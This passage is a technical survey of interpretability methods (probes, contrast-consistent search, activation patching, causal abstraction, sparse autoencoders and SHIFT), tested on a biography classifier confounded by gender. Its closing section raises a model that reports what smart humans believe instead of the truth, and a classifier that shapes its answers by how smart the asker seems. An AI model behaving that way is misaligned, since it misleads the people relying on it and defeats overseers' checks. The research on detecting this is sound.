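A probe is itself a classifier trained on examples, so it too can learn a spurious feature. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using 148 everyday concepts such as "horse" and "car." For each concept, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. For "horse," for example, they then collected images without horses that the probe wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives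 from other images without horses.

The second probe's training data contained no labeled horses. Yet when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested such probes on detecting the real concept, the probes averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By comparison, ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Images that strongly activated the "car" probe suggested that it responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps detecting whether it showed sky.

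Some of the 0.62 similarity is built into the method, because the first probe selected the images that trained the second. The accuracy of 74 percent is harder to dismiss, because it shows how well a probe can score on a concept without training on any examples of it. Still, the ordinary probes had learned something about their concepts. For "dog," moving the activations in the probe's direction raised the classifier's score for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, compared with roughly 50 percent for most unrelated classes.

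These probes were also trained on only 100 images each, without regularization (a penalty on large weights). *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unregularized probes are especially prone to finding directions that the network does not use. In a finite sample, even an unused direction correlates slightly with the label by chance. The paper shows how this can produce a probe that detects the property well, even though changing the activations along its direction has little of the expected effect on the network. More careful training might therefore reduce the problem that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found.

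Another approach reverses the prediction. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the activations from several properties at once and measures how much each contributes after accounting for the others. This helps when properties are partly correlated, but not when gender and profession always agree, because then either one accounts for everything the other does.

### Probes trained without labels

Sometimes nobody can label the training examples, for instance when researchers want to know whether a language model knows the answer to a question that people can't answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was an influential attempt to train a probe for such cases. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No." The probe assigns a probability of being true to each, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes

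(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from answering 50 percent to everything. The hope was that few features besides the model's knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe on a model's activations to give each question a probability p⁺ when it is paired with the answer "yes" and p⁻ when it is paired with "no", by minimising (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring this loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term (h − h)² = 0, and the second term is 0 because one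 of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe could therefore reach zero loss by tracking whether a question has an even number of letters, just as it could by tracking whether the answer is yes. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, which depends on which properties are easy to read from the activations.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, judge whether film reviews were positive. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods recovered the right answers with high accuracy. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

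In a more realistic version, the prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never stated her answer to the question being tested, but almost half of the CCS probes still predicted it. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights. Ordinary probes trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments.

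Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has few enough features that behave like knowledge for people to list them and pick out the right one, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many people and groups. All of those beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own.

They also say their own interpretation is uncertain. The feature that seemed to track Alice's opinion could instead record whether two words in the prompt, each either "positive" or "negative," match. Both explanations fit the results equally well, so the results don't show which concept the probe detects. The classifiers it was meant to explain have the same problem.

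The difficulty remains. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites research in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of a task. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point to proofs that no unsupervised method can recover the variables underlying a dataset without further assumptions about them. A better training objective might avoid "Banana" and "Shed," but it would need an assumption of this kind to separate the model's knowledge from Alice's.

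### What a probe result supports

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more informative than a positive one. A classifier can ignore information in its activations, but it can't use information they lack. However, a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or used too few examples, or the network may encode the property in a way that a linear probe can't read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear signal for sex and race from their image models, a nonlinear probe still detected sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91.

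A linear probe's failure to find a feature is more informative just before the last layer, because the classifier's margin is a linear function of the activations there. If the margin tended to be higher for women than for men, it would itself be a linear probe for gender. So if a well-trained probe can't predict gender from these activations, that is good evidence against such a tendency on the inputs tested. This argument doesn't hold at earlier layers, because later layers can use the activations from earlier ones nonlinearly.

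A probe's success and its failure can both be weak evidence about whether a classifier uses a feature, even though failure is stronger evidence than success. As a made-up example, suppose a gender probe succeeds on 95 percent of classifiers that use gender and on 90 percent of those that don't. Success then multiplies the odds that a classifier uses gender by 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises a 50 percent probability to 51 percent. Failure multiplies the odds by 5/10, which lowers a 50 percent probability to 33 percent.

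## What does changing a feature inside the model prove?

Changing the biography classifier's activations while it runs and seeing what happens to the output is a more direct test than probing of whether the classifier uses gender.

The simplest such change is ablation. A researcher runs the classifier on a biography and records the margin, then runs it on the same biography with one component's activations replaced by a fixed value, such as zero or their average over many biographies. The later layers compute the output from the altered activations, and the difference between the two margins is the component's effect. To ablate a single feature, the researcher changes the activations only along that feature's direction.

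Activation patching replaces a component's activations on one input with its activations on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris." The researcher runs the model on this sentence and saves one component's activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome," the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

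Call the input that the researcher alters the base, x_b, and the other input the source, x_s. Let h_b and h_s be their activations at the chosen place, and let m be the margin. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces h_b with

h′ = h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · v) v

This gives the base the source's value along v and leaves everything else unchanged. The effect of the patch is

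effect = m(x_b with h′ in place of h_b) − m(x_b)

A larger patch is not necessarily more informative. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for two texts of the same length, patching every activation in a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, because the later layers compute the output from that layer alone. Suppose the base describes a male professor and the source a female nurse. Patching the whole layer will make any classifier that is accurate on the ambiguous set output "nurse," whether it uses gender or profession. To find out which concept the classifier uses, the researcher has to patch only part of the layer.

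### Imitating a missing biography

Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for profession and the second for gender. A male professor's biography produces (1, 1) and a female nurse's produces (−1, −1). Patching only the second activation from the nurse's biography into the professor's gives (1, −1). Like flipping s in the earlier example, this imitates the biography of a female professor.

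The imitation is incomplete if later layers can also get gender from elsewhere. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at an early layer of a small language model moved its answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because later layers could still use the other word. A biography may contain "she" in several places, so patching only one could make a classifier seem to depend on gender less than it does.

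It isn't obvious whether a patching result is evidence from internals or just a new behavioral test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a model's behavior as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Patching goes beyond behavior in this sense, because it can distinguish two networks that give the same output on every input. But the researcher still judges the result by an output. The layers after the patch form a smaller classifier that takes activations as input, and patching tests that classifier's behavior. The patch tests for gender only if the second activation represents gender, and researchers have to study the internals to establish that.

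If we are unsure what a patched direction represents, patching it gives weaker evidence about which concept the classifier computes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the direction represents gender and a 20 percent chance that it represents profession. The probability that the patch changes the label is 80 percent for a gender classifier and 20 percent for a profession classifier, so a changed label favors gender over profession by a likelihood ratio of only 4. Repeating the patch on a thousand more biographies doesn't raise this ratio, because every repetition relies on the same assumption about the direction.

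### Testing a hypothesized algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from single features to whole algorithms. The researcher writes down an algorithm the network might implement and maps each variable in it to some of the network's activations. The researcher then swaps values between inputs in both the algorithm and the network. If the mapping is right, the outputs of the two should match after every swap.

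Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that takes two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesized algorithm first computes Y₁, whether the first pair matches, and Y₂, whether the second does, and then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. Take as the base

triangle, triangle; triangle, square

and as the source

square, triangle; triangle, triangle

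The base and source inputs each have exactly one matching pair, so the answer to both is "false." But if the researcher takes Y₁ from the source and keeps Y₂ from the base, both variables are false and the algorithm answers "true." The network should also answer "true" when the researcher swaps the activations mapped to Y₁. A patch that only carried over the source's answer would fail this test, because the network would still answer "false."

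Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy.

For the biographies, there are two algorithms to compare. Both compute a profession variable and a gender variable from the text, but one outputs the profession variable and the other the gender variable. With a male professor as the base and a female nurse as the source, they predict:

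| Swapped variable | "Uses profession" | "Uses gender" |
|---|---|---|
| None | professor | professor |
| Profession | nurse | professor |
| Gender | professor | nurse |
| Both | nurse | nurse |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the algorithms, and they depend entirely on the mapping. If the researcher has labeled the profession direction as gender and the gender direction as profession, a profession classifier will match the "uses gender" column perfectly. A perfect match with the "uses profession" column also doesn't rule out some use of gender, because classifier C from the earlier example would match that column in every row.

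Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns which directions in the network's activations to swap, training them so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables must be restricted, because a flexible enough mapping can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

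### Removing a property altogether

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure a model's use of a property by ablation. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical and other properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in its input.

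| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases accurately, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance (0.085). Six properties are too few for a precise estimate, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a property can be easy to read at a layer without being needed there. BERT may have used them in earlier layers. *LEACE* (2023) later found that removing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, although probes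 read it best at earlier layers.

The first row of the table is much weaker evidence. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones for two of the three.

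They then tried two more precise methods, which delete only about one direction for each value of the property. For grammatical relations, word accuracy fell to 79.5 percent with one method and 86.8 percent with the other, while random removal left it at about 94 percent. BERT seems to use grammatical relations at this layer, but most of the original 87-point drop probably came from removing other information along with them. Since these methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, they could also miss some of the ways BERT uses the property.

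### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can have the expected effect without acting on the feature the network normally uses. Their toy network takes a number x, computes the activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second activation plus the third. The output is therefore always x. The first activation never affects the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries information to it.

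Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5. Patching the third activation changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the patch transfers part of the difference in the first activation to the second, which is normally inactive.

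They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can complete "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary." Earlier research suggested that the model keeps track of which name came first, and that one layer of neurons contributes very little to this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this layer and another in the residual stream, the main channel to which every layer adds its output. They then patched in activations from sentences with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent means the preference disappeared on average.

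| Patched activations | Neuron layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction has no effect on the output of the next weight matrix, like the first activation in the toy network. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the neuron layer but little in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the neuron-layer direction activates a dormant pathway, while the residual-stream direction faithfully represents name order.

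*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling this an illusion. It points out that even the toy network's third activation, the supposedly good direction, has a disconnected part. In the paper's calculation, removing that part reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But the remaining direction is then shorter than length 1, and restoring its length, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. The same is true of the bad direction, so this check can't distinguish the two in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the coordinates swaps the directions' roles.

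The objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch in the neuron layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a model may spread a signal over several components, and that three components with effects as large as this one would be enough to change the answer. Both groups agree that the residual stream carries the information. Patching the entire neuron layer had a slight effect in the opposite direction, so the 46.7 percent is a poor measure of what that layer normally contributes.

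Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general check. If a researcher splits the activations into perpendicular parts, then in a linear approximation the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. DAS often finds such parts because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. On one benchmark, the median score for DAS was two to three times the median for patching the whole state.

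The same can happen with the biographies. For a classifier that uses only profession, replacing the male professor's activations (1, 1) with the female nurse's (−1, −1) changes the margin from 1 to −1. Patching along the direction (0.92, 0.38) changes the activations to (−1.41, 0) and the margin to −1.41. This is the largest effect that any single direction can have, yet the direction includes some gender, which the classifier ignores. Including gender helps because gender also differs between the two biographies, which makes the patch larger. If θ is the angle between the change in the activations and the direction to which the output responds, the largest effect exceeds that of patching everything by a factor of

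½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

Here θ is 45 degrees and the factor is 1.21. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, training DAS to match the effect of patching the whole state, instead of maximizing its own effect, removed most of the excess. But a direction can pass this check and still be wrong. For example, the bad direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network has exactly the same effect as patching all three activations.

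### Activations that no input produces

No biography in the ambiguous set produces the activations (−1.41, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods, including DAS, produce activations outside the model's normal range. This can happen even when each coordinate is normal on its own. If the normal activations fill a disk of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the disk.

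Changing a feature can produce activations that no normal input produces. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the difference affects the output. The network outputs "A" when the sum of three units is above zero. Inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs changes the output to "A", but only by activating the third unit, which is inactive on every normal input of either class. The changed output therefore doesn't show how the network recognizes class A, though it appears to.

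Their remedy is to train DAS to keep patched activations close to the average of normal activations that have the same values of the relevant variables. In an artificial task, this reduced the distance between the patched and normal distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They warn that this training makes activating hidden pathways less likely but doesn't eliminate the risk.

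The remedy is hard to apply to the biographies, because a patch that imitates a female professor should produce activations unlike any in the ambiguous set. They should resemble the activations produced by text about real female professors. A researcher might get those from general text, but would then have to assume that the classifier represents general text the same way it represents biographies.

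### Backup components and inseparable features

Ablation can also miss a feature that the classifier uses. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers ablate one component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can perform its function. The output then barely changes, so the ablated component looks unimportant. To avoid this, researchers can ablate several components together, or hold the later ones at their original activations so that they can't compensate. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 100 components form 4,950 pairs.

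If two features always change together in the available data, more careful ablation doesn't help. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns features from pairs of texts and can't recover sentiment or topic separately if the two always change together within a pair. A removal method trained on the ambiguous set will likewise treat gender and profession as one property. Elazar and colleagues check for collateral damage by giving the removed labels back to the model and testing whether performance recovers. That check would not reveal the problem here, because giving back gender also gives back profession.

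As with probes, the remedy is to find the gender direction in other text, where gender and profession vary separately.

### Correlation, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues use a standard ranking of causal questions to sort out what such experiments support. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
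| Correlation: activations at a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work on new kinds of prompts |
| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

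A gender probe on the biography classifier provides the first kind of evidence. Patching gender provides the second kind if it changes the classifier's labels on average. That result shows that the patch is sufficient to change the labels, but not that gender was necessary for the original ones, because the classifier might have reached them in another way. Joshi and colleagues endorse an earlier recommendation to patch in both directions. For example, a researcher can put altered activations into a normal run to see what breaks, and normal activations into an altered run to see what recovers. They consider this a step toward showing necessity, but not a proof of it. An ablation's effect may also differ on unfamiliar inputs.

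A researcher can run the same biography through a classifier twice, with and without a patch to its activations, and learn what that exact change does to the answer. This can't be done with a patient, because nobody can go back and withhold a drug. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's activations with perfect precision. But the counterfactual claim "the classifier would have answered differently if the professor had been a woman" is about gender, so it also requires that the patch changed everything a different gender would have changed, and nothing else.

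Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, for instance when a patching experiment led to a claim about "the circuit" for a behavior. Some of these may only reflect how the field talks, since Joshi and colleagues gave verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" their usual causal meanings.

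## Can people read off which concept was learned?

To patch or remove gender, a researcher has to think of gender first and then find a direction for it. If the classifier's activations could be expressed as a list of features with recognizable meanings, the researcher could notice gender by reading the list. Individual neurons rarely work as such a list, because most activate on many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to produce one.

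An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. If x is the list of activations at one place in the model, an encoder first computes how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

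x̂ = W_D f + b_D

Training sets the weights W_E and W_D and the constants b_E and b_D. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of W_D is one feature's direction in activation space. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes the SAE to use only a few at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nobody specifies in advance which features the SAE should learn, so people work out afterwards what each one represents, usually by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

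Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on different parts of Pythia-70M, each using about two billion words and word pieces of general text from The Pile, a public collection. Each SAE turned 512 activations into 32,768 possible features. Raters scored the interpretability of neurons and SAE features from 0 to 100. The neurons that mattered most to the biography classifier averaged 36.0, and the SAE features that mattered most averaged 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret. The SAEs also failed to capture between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations, so the list of features leaves out anything the classifier does with that remainder.

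### The four steps of SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT, which has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set, and keep those above a threshold.
2. Have a person inspect each remaining feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
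4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's last layer on the same ambiguous set, with those features still at zero.

Ablating hundreds of thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so the first step uses an approximation. Let m be the classifier's penalty for wrong answers and f a feature's activation. The simplest estimate of what happens to m when f drops to zero is

effect ≈ −f · ∂m/∂f

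This multiplies the slope of m by the distance f has to move. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope at ten points along the way.

In the biography experiment, 67 features passed the threshold. For each, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and at the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature activated on words about women in women's biographies and made the language model more likely to predict "husband" and "née." Another activated on "RN" and "nurse." The researchers judged 55 of the features, including the first example, irrelevant to profession and kept the other 12. Someone who had never suspected that the classifier used gender would have discovered it by inspecting these features.

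They then tested the classifiers on the balanced set. In the table, "gender" is the share of outputs that match the person's gender, with "professor" counting as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50 percent. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Information beyond the ambiguous set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
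|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword classifier | 20 words related to the professions | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, removal only | General text, a person's judgments | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | General text, a person's judgments | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using labels | General text, gender labels on the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
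| 55 neurons removed using labels | Gender labels on the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | Profession labels on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equally large, the combined accuracy on female professors and male nurses equals the profession score minus the gender score plus 50 points. For the original classifier this is about 25 percent, so when gender and profession conflicted, its output followed gender three times in four. Removing the 55 features raised this accuracy to about 85 percent, and retraining raised it to 91 percent. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99 to 93 percent after removal and rose to 95 percent after retraining.

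SHIFT with retraining therefore did as well on profession as a classifier trained on balanced data, without any labeled biographies of female professors. People's judgments were also at least as good as labels for choosing which features to remove. Removing the 55 features that labels showed had the greatest effect on gender accuracy gave the same profession score but a lower score for the worst group. Neurons worked much worse, and Marks and colleagues gave up on having people judge them because almost none had a recognizable meaning.

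To build the keyword classifier, the researchers wrote down 20 words, such as "hospital," "triage," "tenure" and "dissertation," and measured how similar each biography's activations were to the activations for each word. They then trained a new classifier on those 20 similarities. Someone who knows what the professions involve can do this without suspecting that the old classifier used gender. The new classifier can replace a bad one, but it doesn't show what the bad one had learned.

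Finding 55 gender features out of 67 is strong evidence that the classifier learned gender only if the same procedure would find far fewer in a classifier that had learned profession. Any pattern in the activations needs the same comparison. Running the procedure on the classifier trained on balanced data would be a good check. Here the balanced data showed which concept had been learned, but a developer who needed SHIFT would not have such data.

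### Larger models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports the same test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Google's open language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Marks and colleagues had already tested the smaller one. The paper also introduces CircuitLasso, a way to find the influential features with less computation. CircuitLasso trains a linear classifier on the SAE features from a single layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person then reads the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related features to zero.

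| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT, removal only | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, removal only | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Keyword classifier | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
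| Linear probe on SAE features | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

On these models, removal alone did little to improve profession accuracy. It lowered the gender score to 51.6 percent on the smaller model and 52.8 percent on the larger one, so the classifiers had mostly stopped using gender, but they had also become bad at recognizing professions. One likely reason is that setting features to zero shifts the margins, while the last layer keeps the weights and threshold that suited the old ones. Retraining the last layer fixes this, and it needs only the ambiguous set because gender is no longer easily available to that layer.

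The retrained classifier's high score is good evidence that people correctly recognized the gender features. It is weaker evidence about the original classifier, because the retrained one has a new last layer. Conclusions about what the original had learned depend on the list of influential features and on what happened when the researchers removed some of them and changed nothing else.

Simpler methods repair the classifier almost as well as SHIFT. The keyword classifier is 4 points behind SHIFT with retraining on the smaller model and about 1 point behind on the larger one, where it does slightly better on the worst group. The linear probe, which uses the same SAE features with irrelevant ones set to zero, is within 4 points of SHIFT with retraining on the smaller model and within 1 point on the larger one. A developer who only wants a good profession classifier and can list some relevant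 words may not need to inspect any features. CircuitLasso's main advantage over SHIFT is speed. On the larger model it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent reading features.

### Automating the person's judgment

Having people read features is slow, so researchers have automated parts of SHIFT, mainly to compare SAEs with each other. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the text that activated each feature and rated how closely the feature related to gender and to profession. The researchers labeled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the model's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Even then, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance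 and 1 is perfect agreement), and the model often missed real connections.

The later SAEBench test drops this judge. It trains a probe on gender labels and picks the features that contribute most to the probe's output. If d is a feature's direction and w the probe's weights, the feature's score is

(d · w) × (average activation for women − average activation for men)

The test ablates the features with the largest scores, 20 of them in the main results, and measures how much of the possible improvement this achieves:

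(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on the intended concept − original accuracy)

This formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, for Marks and colleagues' results on Pythia-70M. It gives only 0.13 for SHIFT without retraining on Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. In the product pairs, the spurious feature is whether the review is positive.

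A high score shows that the SAE keeps gender and profession in separate features, which SHIFT needs in order to work. It doesn't show that a person could have discovered the problem, because the selection uses gender labels. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found that those that did better on other measures did not always separate concepts better. For most designs, adding features made each one easier to describe in words but made spurious correlations harder to remove. They suspect that larger SAEs split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept behind. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was an exception.

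A feature's description can also be slightly wrong in a way that is easy to miss. When one concept implies another, as "red" implies "color," the penalty on feature activity pushes an SAE to learn "red" and "color except red," because then only one feature has to be active for something red. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but fails to activate on an arbitrary 5 percent of such words. Likewise, removing a feature labeled "female" could leave some female words untouched.

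Like other interpretability methods, SAEs can give plausible results for an untrained network. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights, and automatic ratings of how well people could interpret the features were only slightly lower than for the trained model. The SAEs from the random model did much worse at removing spurious correlations, although Karvonen and colleagues warn that scores on this task are hard to compare across models.

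Some spurious features may not appear in the list. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, argue that SAEs trained on general text miss concepts that are rare in it. They continued training SAEs for Pythia-70M on text similar to five of the biographies. Using these SAEs in SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percent. This shows that the features were better separated, but it doesn't show that people could recognize them, because the features to remove were chosen with labels from the balanced set. A hospital's scanner settings are much rarer in general text than gender, so an SAE trained on such text could easily lack a feature for them.

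### Did the general text give the answer away?

SHIFT is supposed to work without decorrelated inputs, but people interpreted the features using The Pile, which contains plenty of female professors and male nurses. One reader of Marks's proposal objected that the interpretations probably worked because of these cases. If so, SHIFT would not work when no such text exists.

Marks replied that he expected people to interpret the features about as well from the ambiguous set alone. Some of the features activate only on female pronouns, and a person would notice that. The ambiguous set couldn't rule out a feature for "female pronouns that refer to a nurse," but he considered this far-fetched. He conceded that such alternatives could be a more serious problem in larger models with subtler behavior.

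His reply is plausible for this example because features activate on particular words. Gender and profession always agree for a whole biography, but "she" and "RN" are different words, and a person can see which one activates a feature. Looking at the words wouldn't help with a feature that activates only at the end of a text and summarizes all of it, or with two properties that always show up in the same word.

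General text may matter even more for training the SAE than for interpreting it. Suppose two properties have perpendicular directions and are always present together, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activations with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. So an SAE trained only on data where the two always occur together would tend to learn one combined feature, and a person could not remove one property without the other. SHIFT therefore follows the rules of Marks's hard version, but it needs text in which the relevant properties sometimes occur separately, even if none of that text concerns the classifier's task.

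### When the features are as ambiguous as the classifiers

Marks has a more fundamental worry about using his method on a language model that knows more than any human expert. (Getting at what such a model knows is called "eliciting latent knowledge.") Suppose one classifier built on the model labels statements by whether they are true, and another labels them by whether smart people think they are true. The two agree on every statement people can check. Marks expects the method to mostly succeed at finding the influential features but fail completely at deciding which of them are relevant to the task. One classifier might use a feature for "true" and the other a feature for "true according to smart humans," and he sees no way to tell these features apart with current methods.

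People interpret a feature by its input and output behavior, meaning the inputs that activate it and the words it makes more likely. If the two features activate on the same checkable statements and both promote "yes," comparing them presents the same problem as comparing the two classifiers. SHIFT avoided this with the biographies because gender features are easy to recognize. Even in the harder case, some features would be suspicious. One commenter on Marks's proposal gave the example of a classifier that uses a feature for "how smart is the person asking?" to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it.

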